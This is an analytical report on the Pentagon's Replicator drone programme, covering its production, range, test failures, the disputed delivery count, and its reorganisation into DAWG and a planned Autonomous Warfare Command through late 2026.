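Factory output is a better explanation, at least for the Switchblade. AeroVironment says it raised production of the Switchblade 600 from 40 a month to 240 within a year. Replicator's first deliveries came in late May 2024, 15 months before the deadline, which is enough time to build 600 drones at the lower rate or 3,600 at the higher one. Replicator also had to share this output with other buyers, including allied forces and the Army, which signed a separate five-year contract for Switchblades worth $990 million, according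 to TWZ's *Army Just Signed $1B Deal For Massive Order Of Switchblade Kamikaze Drones*. If the increase came late in the period, a total in the hundreds is about what one would expect.

The Journal reported similar problems with other systems, some of which were too expensive or too slow to make in the quantity the Pentagon needed. Part of the budget also went to boats and software, and the second year's money came too late to pay for much before the deadline.

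### Range in the Pacific

The Congressional Research Service questions whether Replicator's systems have the range and can handle the weather for a war in the Pacific. The Taiwan Strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest point. A Switchblade 600 can operate about 25 miles from its controller, while the Army's two scout drones can operate only about 6 miles from theirs.

The Switchblade's radio link limits its range. At its cruising speed of 70 miles an hour, it would travel about 47 miles in 40 minutes of flight. A better network, or software that could finish the mission without the operator, might add some range, but the drone still could not cross the strait. Someone would have to bring the drones close to the fighting, by placing them on Taiwan before a war or carrying them there on ships and aircraft. Sending an expensive ship within 25 miles of the target would undo much of the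 advantage of using cheap drones.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, made a similar distinction in November 2024. Drones were part of his "Hellscape" plan for a war in the Taiwan Strait, and he said they were ideal in enclosed waters, where they could keep an enemy from using the sea. But the United States would also have to supply its forces on Okinawa across a wide stretch of ocean, which requires control of the air and sea. He said the country could not gain that control just because "we got some drones". When DefenseScoop asked whether he would put many of them on ships and aircraft to avoid depending on allied territory, he said, "Probably, yeah."

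Replicator's defenders answer that range was not the only consideration. Hicks and Sherman write that the initiative was "never just about buying drones", and Kumar's advice to scale what was ready is consistent with that view. A short-range weapon already in production could show that the Pentagon was able to buy cheap drones quickly, and longer-range ones could follow. The second batch included secret long-range strike weapons, and a Dive-LD can stay at sea for 10 days.

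This explains why the Switchblade came first, but it does not make the drone more useful in the Pacific. Hicks had presented Replicator as a way to counter China's military mass within two years, and she and Sherman write that Indo-Pacific Command had put such systems at the top of its list for DIU. The Switchblade was also an easy test of the process, because the Army already wanted it. Buying it faster showed that senior officials could speed up an existing purchase, but not that they could bring in a new weapon suited to the Pacific.

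Paparo still supported the effort a year later. "It's alive," he said of Replicator in December 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). By then, the Pentagon's inspector general had examined whether the first batch could meet his command's needs. The report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, 2025), is classified, and there is no redacted version.

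## What had been delivered by the August 2025 deadline, and what failed in tests

In July 2025, a month before Replicator's deadline, the Navy ran a test off California to demonstrate the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it on 20 August. One boat came from the start-up Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies, which was building dozens of drone boats a month.

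A few weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, a support boat was towing another BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention after the rescue.

Both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software, a person with direct knowledge told Reuters. DIU, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris after the collision. L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats, would not discuss the contract but said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. L3Harris also held one of Replicator's contracts for coordination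 software, which Responsible Statecraft treats as separate from the paused contract.

Anduril's Lattice, another of the coordination products chosen for Replicator, had failed in May. More than a dozen drone boats running it automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Military personnel worked through the night until 9 a.m. to tow them ashore. In a follow-up report, four sailors wrote that Anduril had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software's configuration at once, as quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

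The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied in a blog post that it fails "a lot" when testing, and that the reported failures were a tiny share of its tests. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that companies that disrupt an industry should expect others to look for ways to knock them down. Anduril has a point that the failures should be judged against the number of tests, but a low failure rate would not address the sailors' complaints about safety and the company's advice.

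The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Military Is Struggling to Deploy AI Weapons* (2025) had already described other problems that September. Mezha, a Ukrainian news site, lists them without naming the makers: in recent tests in California, drones failed to launch, steering failed on uncrewed boats, and software made errors identifying objects. A recognition error is more dangerous than a failed launch because it could send a weapon at the wrong ship. Recognition is also hard to improve on a cheap machine. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that can run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. There is little training data from the sea, and a chief strategy officer at one boat-maker told him that uncrewed ships still struggle to notice whales.

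In November, after the deadline, two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A military plane released one to test its flight and surveillance, and it nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. The other spiralled down in a separate test, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Reuters, which broke the story, described a gap between Anduril's claims of battlefield readiness and the performance of some of its drones. The Marines had received the Altius-600 through Replicator as an attack drone, so a failed surveillance flight from an aircraft is only indirect evidence of how well their weapon works.

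The day after the July collision became public, Aditi Kumar told the Brookings panel that the Pentagon was learning a lot and "blowing up some boats", which she said was what testing meant. This is a fair defence, because engineers run trials to find faults. The Navy was also attempting something harder than Ukraine had done. Ukrainian drone boats cost close to $250,000 each and most have a remote pilot, while the American ones were supposed to move in groups without human command and could cost a few million dollars each. But the trials came late, and engineers who find a basic fault in July have little chance of fixing it, retesting the boats and getting them to trained crews by August.

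### Why mixed groups are hard to control

The California boats came from several manufacturers, and some of their software came from other companies. Replicator depended on such combinations working. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of the Journal's reporting, the Pentagon struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them. Kumar said the technology became much more complex above about 30 machines, and that neither groups of one model nor mixed groups were ready. General Berger thought people could at least picture how a swarm of similar aircraft would work. He thought they had considered boats and underwater vehicles less, and that coordinating aircraft with vessels at sea was even further off.

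Each manufacturer designs its own controls. When the coordinating software sends a command to hold position, one boat model might run its engine to correct for the current while another cuts its engine and drifts. Each competing software package needs a translator for every model, so three packages and six models require 18 translators. If all the companies adopt a common format, they need only nine, one for each package and model. The format standardizes only the wording of commands, so engineers still have to test how each machine responds.

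Every machine also needs a rule for what to do when messages stop arriving. Stopping is usually safe for a boat on its own, but in a group a stopped boat is an obstacle. If a boat moving at 30 knots has information about the others that is five seconds old, it has travelled about 77 metres since then. In July a moving boat hit a stalled one, but the public accounts do not establish whether a late or missing message caused the collision.

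The machines need a shared map as well. If a drone and a boat each report an enemy ship, at positions 200 metres apart, they may have seen two ships, or one ship with an error in either machine's clock or navigation. Software that mistakes one ship for two sends weapons at empty water, and software that mistakes two for one leaves a ship untargeted. Developers need a lot of recorded data to tune these judgements, and the Pentagon's data was scattered. T.S. Allen of DIU said his team spent about six months just gathering test results and data from units into a few places where developers could use them.

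Once there is a map, software has to decide which machine attacks which target. A computer can do this quickly if it knows every machine's position, fuel and weapon. But jamming may split the group in two, leaving each half with a different map. Both halves might then send a drone at the nearest ship and leave the next one untouched. The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the group. Ten machines form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. A mesh network avoids linking every pair, but each relay adds delay and can fail.

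One drone's error can also spread to others. If a drone mistakes a fishing boat for a warship and shares the sighting, every machine that uses the shared map may act on it. Running the same software makes a mixed group easier to command, but it also creates a single point of failure, so the machines can fail together even without exchanging bad information. More than a dozen boats went idle in the May exercise. If each boat had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the odds of twelve particular boats all failing would be less than one in a thousand trillion, so a common cause was far more likely than bad luck. In their report, the sailors pointed to the software's configuration.

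The services bought the vehicles, but the software was supposed to work across all of them, and Kumar said the Pentagon still had to decide who would own and maintain it. In April 2025 the Navy's drone-boat office advertised a successful demonstration of software controlling BlackSea's vessels. The deputy defense secretary's chief of staff publicly replied that the programme seemed to duplicate other Pentagon work. Kumar admitted that when Hicks promised "multiple thousands" in 2023, most of the team focused immediately on hardware, and that she wished she had thought about software earlier. Units could use individual Switchblades or scout drones without coordination software, but the collective behaviour Hicks had promised was still in trials at the deadline.

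### How many drones arrived

The number of systems Replicator delivered and its exact target are both classified. Some executives whose companies held contracts told The Washington Times (2025) that they never learned the target. The remaining evidence is public statements, which refer to different stages of a purchase.

| Date | Source | Claim | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Hicks, in her last major speech in office | "On track" to meet the goal | None, a forecast |
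| June 2025 | Pete Hegseth, defense secretary, to Congress | "Enormous strides toward" delivering and fielding multiple thousands | None, no number given |
| 21 August 2025 | Allen, at Brookings | Hundreds sent to troops, thousands more on contract | Delivered and ordered |
| September 2025 | Congressional Research Service | Only hundreds | Fielded |
| June 2026 | Hicks and Sherman | Cannot say whether the goal was met on time | None |
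| August 2026 | Steckler | Only hundreds, most of them Switchblades | Delivered |

Hegseth's testimony about strides toward fielding thousands of systems could be true even if very few had been fielded, though it sounds like a claim of success. He added that the next budget would pay for thousands more.

Allen's statement is the best evidence, because he ran the programme and gave a range. He stressed that the drones had gone to the armed forces and "not just" to an exercise in Indiana. He had left in June, though, so he could not count drones delivered in the last two months. He said he considered the result "sort of mission accomplished", but a headline that day dropped the "sort of". Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, also reported him as saying that the goal had been on track when he left. MeriTalk reported him as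 saying that thousands more were "rolling off the assembly line", but according to the Brookings transcript, he said that thousands were on contract and that drones were still coming off the line, which does not mean that thousands were nearly finished.

The Congressional Research Service evidently took its figure of "hundreds" from Allen, who had spoken at Brookings a month earlier, but it wrote "fielded" where he had referred to delivery. Later articles cited the research service as though it had made its own count, so much of the apparent agreement on the figure rests on Allen's statement.

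His figure has some independent support. Several current and former officials also suggested hundreds, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, and people familiar with the programme told the Journal that it had missed its goal. Steckler interviewed two officials who had worked on it. All these sources were anonymous, but nobody has publicly claimed that thousands had arrived by the deadline.

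"Hundreds" could mean anything from 200 to 999, which is between a tenth and a half of 2,000, the smallest number that "multiple thousands" could reasonably mean. A rush in the last two months before the deadline could have closed the gap, but this is unlikely. At AeroVironment's higher production rate of 240 Switchblades a month, two months would add 480, even if every one went to Replicator. Added to 999, that makes fewer than 1,500, so other manufacturers would have had to deliver more than 500 systems in the same two months to reach 2,000.

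Steckler's finding that most of the delivered systems were Switchblades also matters for the promise to field systems "in multiple domains". If 600 systems had arrived, for example, fewer than 300 would have been boats, scout drones or other weapons.

The Pentagon has not settled the question. In August 2025, DIU was still reporting that it was on track to deliver the planned quantity, according to the Belfer Center study. A week after the Brookings event, DIU's director of commercial engagement described Replicator as a "prototype effort" that it was handing over to the services. That is a much smaller goal than fielding thousands of systems, and a prototype effort can succeed without reaching any particular number. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the administration was ensuring a "successful transition" of proven systems to their users but gave no figures.

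The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General issued its classified evaluation on 2 September 2025, just after the deadline. The evaluation examines whether the first batch suited the Pacific. That question is more important than the dispute over numbers, which releasing the evaluation might not settle.

Hicks and Sherman suggest Replicator may have reached its goal since the deadline. This is plausible if manufacturers completed the thousands of systems Allen's team ordered. It would mean the Pentagon could buy as many drones as Hicks wanted, but not within two years.

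People who worked on Replicator disagree about why it fell short. Those who spoke to The Washington Times offered several explanations:

- The buying system took too long to get from a signed contract to a drone in a unit's hands.
- DIU favoured new companies, some of which had only prototypes.
- Natural disasters, including wildfires in California, may have disrupted some factories.
- The Trump administration gave Replicator "an extremely low priority" when it took office.
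- The services bought fewer drones during the change of administration, and DIU had to make purchases of its own to compensate.

Others have told reporters that the services, rather than DIU, pushed for systems that were not ready. Each explanation blames someone else, and most come from people with a stake in the answer. The claim of low priority fits the drop in purchases but fits less well with Hegseth's praise in June. Hicks and Sherman say the programme was on track when they left in January 2025, which would mean the problem arose in the last seven months before the deadline. But a programme can look on track while it is placing orders and fall behind once factories have to fill them. The monthly delivery figures that would show when it fell behind are secret.

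### New drones without new doctrine

Steckler writes that Replicator came with no reforms to doctrine or organisation, so units received new systems without guidance on how to use them. Doctrine is an armed force's agreed way of fighting, and organisation covers which unit holds a weapon, who commands it and how many people look after it. A unit can learn to fly a drone in a few weeks and still not know what role the drone should play in a battle.

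When an Army brigade receives Switchblade 600s, somebody has to decide who may approve a strike, because the drone can hit a tank 25 miles away, possibly in an area where another unit is operating. Somebody also has to keep helicopters and artillery shells out of the drone's path and find a radio frequency that the brigade's own jammers are not blocking. The crews could belong to the infantry or the artillery, and they need people to store and charge the batteries. Until the Army settles these questions, every commander has to improvise.

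Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, saw the Army give helicopter units a drone that did not suit them. Infantry brigades had valued the Shadow, an older reconnaissance drone, for its limited job of watching the ground. For the helicopter units, it took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. Some helicopter units left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat.

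Some Replicator systems proved useful. Allen described an Army brigade commander who took over a unit with no modern drones and then received Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s. In exercises, the commander found them among his most lethal weapons, though his staff then spent about an hour going through a list of things that still needed fixing. The Journal's sources, however, said the military had struggled to work out how to use some of the systems in the field.

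Berger wanted to give troops a "60% solution" quickly, without waiting for doctrine, and let them work out what it was good for, since junior Marines have ideas that generals never will. This makes sense for the first few hundred drones, because nobody can write good instructions for a weapon that no unit has used. But it makes early deliveries partly an experiment, so a commander can't count on them in a war as he would on established weapons. Training centres also need their own drones, sometimes before front-line units get any, as Berger pointed out, and those would come out of the same few hundred.

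Steckler's criticism may also apply more to individual units than to the Pacific as a whole. Kumar said the regional commands were responsible for working out how to use the systems in their own war plans. According to Hicks and Sherman, Admiral Paparo said in December 2025 that his forces were "exercising to it live" in secure spaces. He could therefore have had a detailed plan for the drones while a brigade elsewhere had almost none.

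Allen saw a deeper obstacle in how the services see their mission. Ukraine has used drones mainly for denial, which means stopping an enemy from using an area of land, sea or air. He said almost nobody in the American forces sees denial as their main job, because they aim for superiority, which means controlling the area and using it themselves. A service that thinks this way will treat cheap drones as a useful extra and spend most of its money elsewhere. Allen did not claim that the services were wrong, but he thought they still had to find out through experiments where drones fitted, and that in ten years denial might matter more than they had assumed.

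### Was the process the real product?

Replicator's supporters say that counting drones is the wrong way to judge the program. Doug Beck, who led DIU until August 2025, told The Washington Times that half of DIU's purpose was to enable the Pentagon to repeat such purchases on a larger scale. Kumar said at Brookings that earlier reformers had drawn up long lists of everything wrong with the Pentagon and tried to fix it all at once. Her team, she said, only had to deliver thousands of drones and would solve whatever problems it met on the way.

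Replicator did produce some lasting solutions. Small companies often lacked the computer security that the Pentagon requires, so officials set up a process to help them get it. Allen also had his team decide what to keep secret about the systems during development instead of afterwards, and Kumar said later projects could do the same. He thought the services had become comfortable with DIU's open competitions and with companies they didn't usually buy from. He expected them to use the July 2025 reconciliation money to run the equivalent of five or six Replicators by themselves.

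Hicks and Sherman estimate that this law put $4 billion to $8 billion, at least four times Replicator's original budget, into expanding the kinds of systems that Replicator bought. They base the figure on their own reading of the budget lines and say that neither the Pentagon nor Congress is likely to confirm it. The added money shows only that Congress wanted more drones, and by 2025 the war in Ukraine was a strong reason to want them, with or without Replicator.

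A better test is whether later programmes adopted the method. In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator had not been a template for Hegseth's reforms of weapons buying. It called Replicator "one of many case studies" of how the department used to go around its own system, and said the new rules should make this unnecessary. The two approaches did differ, though the administration also had a political motive for distancing itself from a Biden-era project. Hicks left the normal process in place and used her authority to hurry a few systems through it, while Hegseth abolished the process for approving military requirements. The committees Hicks used to run Replicator appeared to have been sidelined by then.

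The counter-drone effort, Replicator 2, is the clearest case of direct reuse, because it kept the name under a new Army-led task force. The task force announced its first purchase in January 2026. The original drone work went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). An opinion article in Defense One (2026) describes DAWG as a move away from Replicator's "ad-hoc, hardware-first approach" towards permanent funding and a focus on software. If that is right, DAWG learned at least as much from Replicator's weaknesses as from its strengths.

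The method also depended on close attention from senior leaders, which is hard to extend to many programmes. When an audience member at Brookings asked about running 50 Replicators at once, Kumar and Allen both answered that senior leaders would not have enough time. Allen added that programme managers as good as those he had worked with were in limited supply. Hicks had overseen Replicator closely, and the reported drop in the services' purchases came during the transition after she left. The change of administration alone could explain that drop. Even so, a process that needs close oversight from the Pentagon's second-ranking official can speed up only a few purchases at a time.

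One of the Pentagon's quickest drone purchases was made outside Replicator. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for a one-way attack drone called LUCAS, and American forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later. Steckler traces the contract to a Pentagon scheme for buying innovative technology, which began in 2022, a year before Hicks announced Replicator.

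## From a small office to a planned military command, August 2025 to December 2026

Around the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon split Replicator in two. The drones went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body inside Special Operations Command, which runs elite units such as the Navy SEALs. Replicator 2, the counter-drone effort, went to an Army-led task force. Over the next 15 months, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth placed both under a new drone manager, then announced a military command for uncrewed forces called Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom). He wants to open it in October 2027.

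### Replicator's two successors

In November 2025, the Pentagon confirmed the drones' move in a statement to The Washington Times (2025). Lieutenant General Francis Donovan, the deputy head of Special Operations Command, would lead DAWG. Two former officials warned that the new group might run into problems that Replicator's team had already worked through. One of them hoped DAWG would remember that established contractors often can't raise production quickly, while start-ups with venture capital can.

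Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in December that DAWG was working with Admiral Paparo on larger one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on their targets. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, would buy small ones for front-line units. The move to larger drones, reported in Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’: Biden-era Replicator drone initiative lives on as DAWG*, addressed one of the main complaints about the Switchblade, its short range. An opinion article, Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, said DAWG also wanted software that it could load onto any cheap airframe. The Pentagon chose a program from Shield AI to pilot LUCAS, SpektreWorks' one-way attack drone.

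By March 2026 DAWG had a new director, Major General Steven Marks. In his written testimony to the Senate, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026), he described operators and engineers working side by side and testing equipment until they found its limits. He compared this approach with that of Rubicon, a Russian drone unit that has its own funding, buys centrally, trains its own operators and hunts Ukrainian artillery and supply hubs behind the front. "This model works," he wrote of DAWG. But he gave no number of drones, contracts or trained units, so senators had little to check the claim against.

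A year after Replicator 2 began in September 2024, Hegseth ordered the Army to close the existing joint counter-drone office and set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401. Small Wars Journal's *Establishment of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2025) reproduces the order. In January 2026, the task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase, the DroneHunter F700 drone, which catches other drones in a net. The announcement came about 16 months after Replicator 2 began, while the first Replicator had delivered drones to troops within nine months. The comparison is a little unfair, because the task force was only about four months old.

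Besides buying interceptors, the task force has to help the services' counter-drone systems work together. A base might use an Army radar, an Air Force jammer and a Navy gun, and if they can't share information, two crews may fire at the same drone while another gets through. DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) records that in June 2026 the inspector general changed the subject of a planned evaluation from whether the services were following the task force's guidance to whether counter-drone systems worked together.

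### The $54.6 billion request

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to give it $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

However, the two figures cover different things. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request was for "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and maintenance. The 2026 figure was for one small office, so some of the apparent increase is probably money that would otherwise have appeared in the services' own budgets.

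Only about $1 billion of the request was in the regular yearly budget. The rest depended on a new reconciliation law, like the one Congress passed in July 2025. According to the Defense One article, one reason for this choice was that DAWG did not have enough contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers to commit $54.6 billion in a year, and it would have up to five years to commit reconciliation money.

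Senate appropriators disliked the arrangement. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argued that companies invest in factories when they expect steady orders, which a single large payment does not guarantee. They also said that reconciliation money had moved slowly. Almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the law's defence money. Funds are obligated when the government legally commits them, usually by signing a contract, and are paid out later.

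By November the new reconciliation bill looked very unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion version was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He said any smaller version would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* on 23 November that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations panel, had said Congress was "out of time".

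Congress had not settled the regular defence budget either, although fiscal 2027 had begun on 1 October. The money for drones stood as follows at the start of December:

| Money | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Approved by Congress |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027, regular budget | About $1 billion | Requested |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027, reconciliation | About $53.6 billion | Requested, with little chance of passing |
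| Senate committee's addition for DAWG | $3 billion | In a committee bill |
| Senate committee's addition for Task Force 401 | $2 billion | In a committee bill |

None of these figures shows how much was spent. Marks told the Senate that DAWG had made "efficient use" of money from the 2025 law, but he did not say how much it had used.

The Senate committee's bill moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's $350 billion in reconciliation requests into the regular budget. That was about a fifth of the total, but DAWG got only about 6 percent of what it had wanted from reconciliation. By contrast, the administration had asked for about $43 billion in one-time money to start long-term missile contracts, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for such contracts. Mike Gallagher had worried in 2023 that drones would take money from missiles, but in this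 bill the senators gave missiles priority.

If Congress approved both the committee's $3 billion and the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would have about $4 billion. That is 7 percent of the $54.6 billion, but about 18 times DAWG's 2026 budget and four times what Hicks had planned for Replicator over two years. The senators also spread the extra money across the military services. Replicator's money had been divided the same way, which gave the services a say over its purchases.

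### One manager for most drones

Hegseth had already tried to limit the services' control. On 29 June 2026 he created a direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who would answer only to him and his deputy, Stephen Feinberg. The Department of War, a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025, issued the order as *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). It covers aircraft of up to about 1,300 pounds, most uncrewed boats, ground robots, swarming software and counter-drone weapons. The services keep large programmes such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet, according to Scanlon's *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026).

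The manager has several powers that DIU lacked when it ran Replicator:

- Budgets: the manager can order changes to a service's budget request for drones, and Feinberg settles any dispute.
- Contracts: the manager can choose which office handles a purchase and tell it to put drones first.
- Standards: the manager sets common technical rules so that machines and software from different companies can connect.
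- Testing: the manager decides when a design is ready for mass production and can stop a system from reaching units.
- Secrecy: the manager can decide what to classify.

These powers would have helped Hicks. But the services still sign the contracts and hold the funds, and Congress must still approve large transfers between accounts. The directors of DAWG and Task Force 401 now also answer to the manager, but their staff have not moved. The new office therefore relies largely on authority over people who work for other organizations.

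Hegseth's order named nobody to the post. When the Pentagon published the order on 1 July, a spokesperson would not tell DefenseScoop whether the office had even an interim director. All the order's deadlines ran from the appointment, so a manager who started on 1 July would have had until 29 September to list the programmes in the portfolio and until late October to plan the main changes. Hegseth announced AutoWarCom on 30 September, one day after the first of those deadlines would have passed.

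The Pentagon had already used this kind of manager for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, and then for submarines and some large Air Force programmes. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026) noted that the effect on the services' existing drone offices was unclear. The Army, for instance, had reorganised its buying offices only the year before.

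The Navy's record helps explain why Hegseth wanted a single manager. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), published in June, summarises the agency's classified report from March 2025, which found that changes of leadership and priorities kept the Navy from investing efficiently in uncrewed systems. The Navy also organised its purchases around types of vessel and aircraft, so drone boats competed for money with submarines and aircraft carriers and received little. Navy leaders called for faster, step-by-step development in 2021 but had not put it into practice four years later. They agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations in March 2025, but all three were still open in June 2026.

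In August the Navy appointed its own acting manager for robotic systems. The Department of the Navy (2026) admitted in its announcement to "years of fragmented requirements, resourcing, and acquisition practices". The appointment could satisfy GAO's first recommendation, to manage these systems as one portfolio. It also gives most Navy drone boats two portfolio managers, one in the Navy and one above it at the Pentagon. The Navy said the two would work "in concert". If they disagree, the Pentagon's manager has more power, because Hegseth gave that office the final say on when most drone programmes may move to the next stage.

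### Autonomous Warfare Command

A portfolio manager buys equipment, and the order of 29 June states that nothing in it extends to using forces in operations, which is a combatant command's job. Each combatant command is led by a four-star general or admiral, has forces from several services, and covers either a region or a function such as cyber operations.

In the spring of 2026 Hegseth was planning a smaller, "sub-unified" command within an existing one. Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, set up its own autonomous warfare command that April, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Donovan, who had left DAWG to lead Southern Command, ordered its creation.

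In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed allowing, but not requiring, the Pentagon to create a four-star command for robotic systems. Officials told reporters that the idea was influenced by Ukraine and Russia, which had both set up separate uncrewed forces during their war. One official also cited Replicator and asked how the military could train drone forces and deliver them "in a coherent way" to regional commanders. The committee decided after a "very long, very spirited" debate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

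Hegseth chose the larger version. At the Marine base in Quantico on 30 September, he said AutoWarCom would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wanted people who use drones to work directly with those who build them, and funding decisions to be made closer to front-line units. Each service would also create career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

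He gave a temporary team, Project Agincourt, a year to prepare the command. The team is named after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger French army. Owen West took leave from his job as director of DIU to lead it with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who had led the development of uncrewed boats and aircraft.

On 30 November the two men sent the rest of the Pentagon a one-page schedule. DefenseScoop obtained it, and Vincent (2026) described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

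| Step | Deadline | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on robotics careers | 4 December 2026 | The Pentagon |
| Consult Congress on buying powers and "service-like authorities" | 31 December 2026 | Nobody for the talks, but new powers would need a law |
| Nominate a commander | 7 January 2027 | The president, then the Senate |
| Begin initial operations | 1 October 2027 | Congress, for the money and any new powers |

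The president already has a general legal power to create unified commands, which Trump used for Space Command during his first term, although Vincent writes that a new one needs authorisation in law. The "service-like authorities" are more likely to depend on Congress. Unlike most combatant commands, a military service can train its own people, run its own budget and buy its own equipment. Special Operations Command can do much of this because Congress gave it those powers in the 1980s.

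West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress passes nothing, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". AutoWarCom could then open on time with powers that Hegseth delegates to it, but a later secretary could revoke them with a memo.

Money is a more immediate problem. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the Pentagon had planned to pay for the command's start from the same reconciliation bill that Rogers and Coons now expect to fail. The 2027 date is easier to meet than it sounds, because it is for initial operational capability, which means that an organisation can start its work with some of its people and equipment. A headquarters with a commander and a small staff might qualify without adding any drones to the force.

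### What the new buying rules could speed up

Hegseth had also changed the rules for buying weapons in general. In November 2025 he ended the joint requirements process, in which officials compared the services' requests for new weapons before approving them, and set up three decision-making forums in its place. According to Wichita Liberty's *Pentagon Transformation*, which summarizes his speech, he said the old process took 300 days just to approve documents.

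For an ordinary programme this could save most of a year. It would have saved Replicator very little, because Hicks had skipped this step at the start. The old process was meant to stop the services from buying duplicate weapons or ones that could not work together. The collisions and failed trials off California suggest how serious incompatibility can be with drones. The portfolio manager's technical standards could serve the same purpose faster, if somebody enforces them.

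The other main change is that portfolio acquisition executives replaced separate programme offices. An executive in charge of three competing drones could in principle drop the worst and put more effort into the best, whereas three separate offices would each defend their own. The Navy began with five such executives and added three more in May 2026, for aviation, mission systems and munitions, according to the Department of the Navy's *Navy Advances Acquisition Reform Strategy* (2026).

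But these families still mostly follow types of equipment. If the Navy wanted an attack drone that flies from an uncrewed boat, the executives for aviation, munitions and surface vessels could all claim it. GAO had criticised the Navy for this kind of division. The drone manager may be able to settle such cases, but the position adds another office to a system that Hegseth was trying to simplify.

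In its July 2026 assessment of the Pentagon's costliest weapons, GAO also found that seven of the eight programmes it examined on the faster track for prototypes still relied on immature technology. Some programmes were leaving the track without a weapon that troops could use. Several of the largest programmes had postponed important steps without changing their delivery dates, so GAO expects the average delivery time, already more than 12 years, to rise further. Since 2022 GAO has urged the Pentagon to deliver a basic version first and improve it later. The Pentagon has agreed with many of these recommendations but has not fully carried them out.

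Hegseth's reforms were less than eight months old when GAO published this, too soon to judge them, and few of the weapons GAO studied resemble a small drone. But immature technology was also one of Replicator's problems. If officials approve an unfinished drone 300 days sooner, engineers still have to finish it, so the delay may move from approval to testing.

### Lost time or a permanent home?

These reorganizations can be read as lost time. If AutoWarCom opens on schedule, responsibility for Replicator's drones will have passed from DIU to DAWG, then to DAWG under a portfolio manager, and then at least partly to a new command, in about 26 months. Hicks had allowed 24 months to choose, buy and field thousands of systems. Leaders changed too. DIU had three directors, one of them acting, between August 2025 and September 2026, and then lost the third to Project Agincourt. DAWG changed directors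 within months. The best evidence that such turnover does harm comes from GAO's auditors, who directly linked the Navy's poor progress to changing leaders and priorities.

The reorganisation may have done less damage than the list of new offices suggests. Hegseth mostly changed who gives orders and left the staff of DAWG and Task Force 401 in place. The Drone Dominance competitions also went ahead, so the Pentagon kept buying drones while it reorganised.

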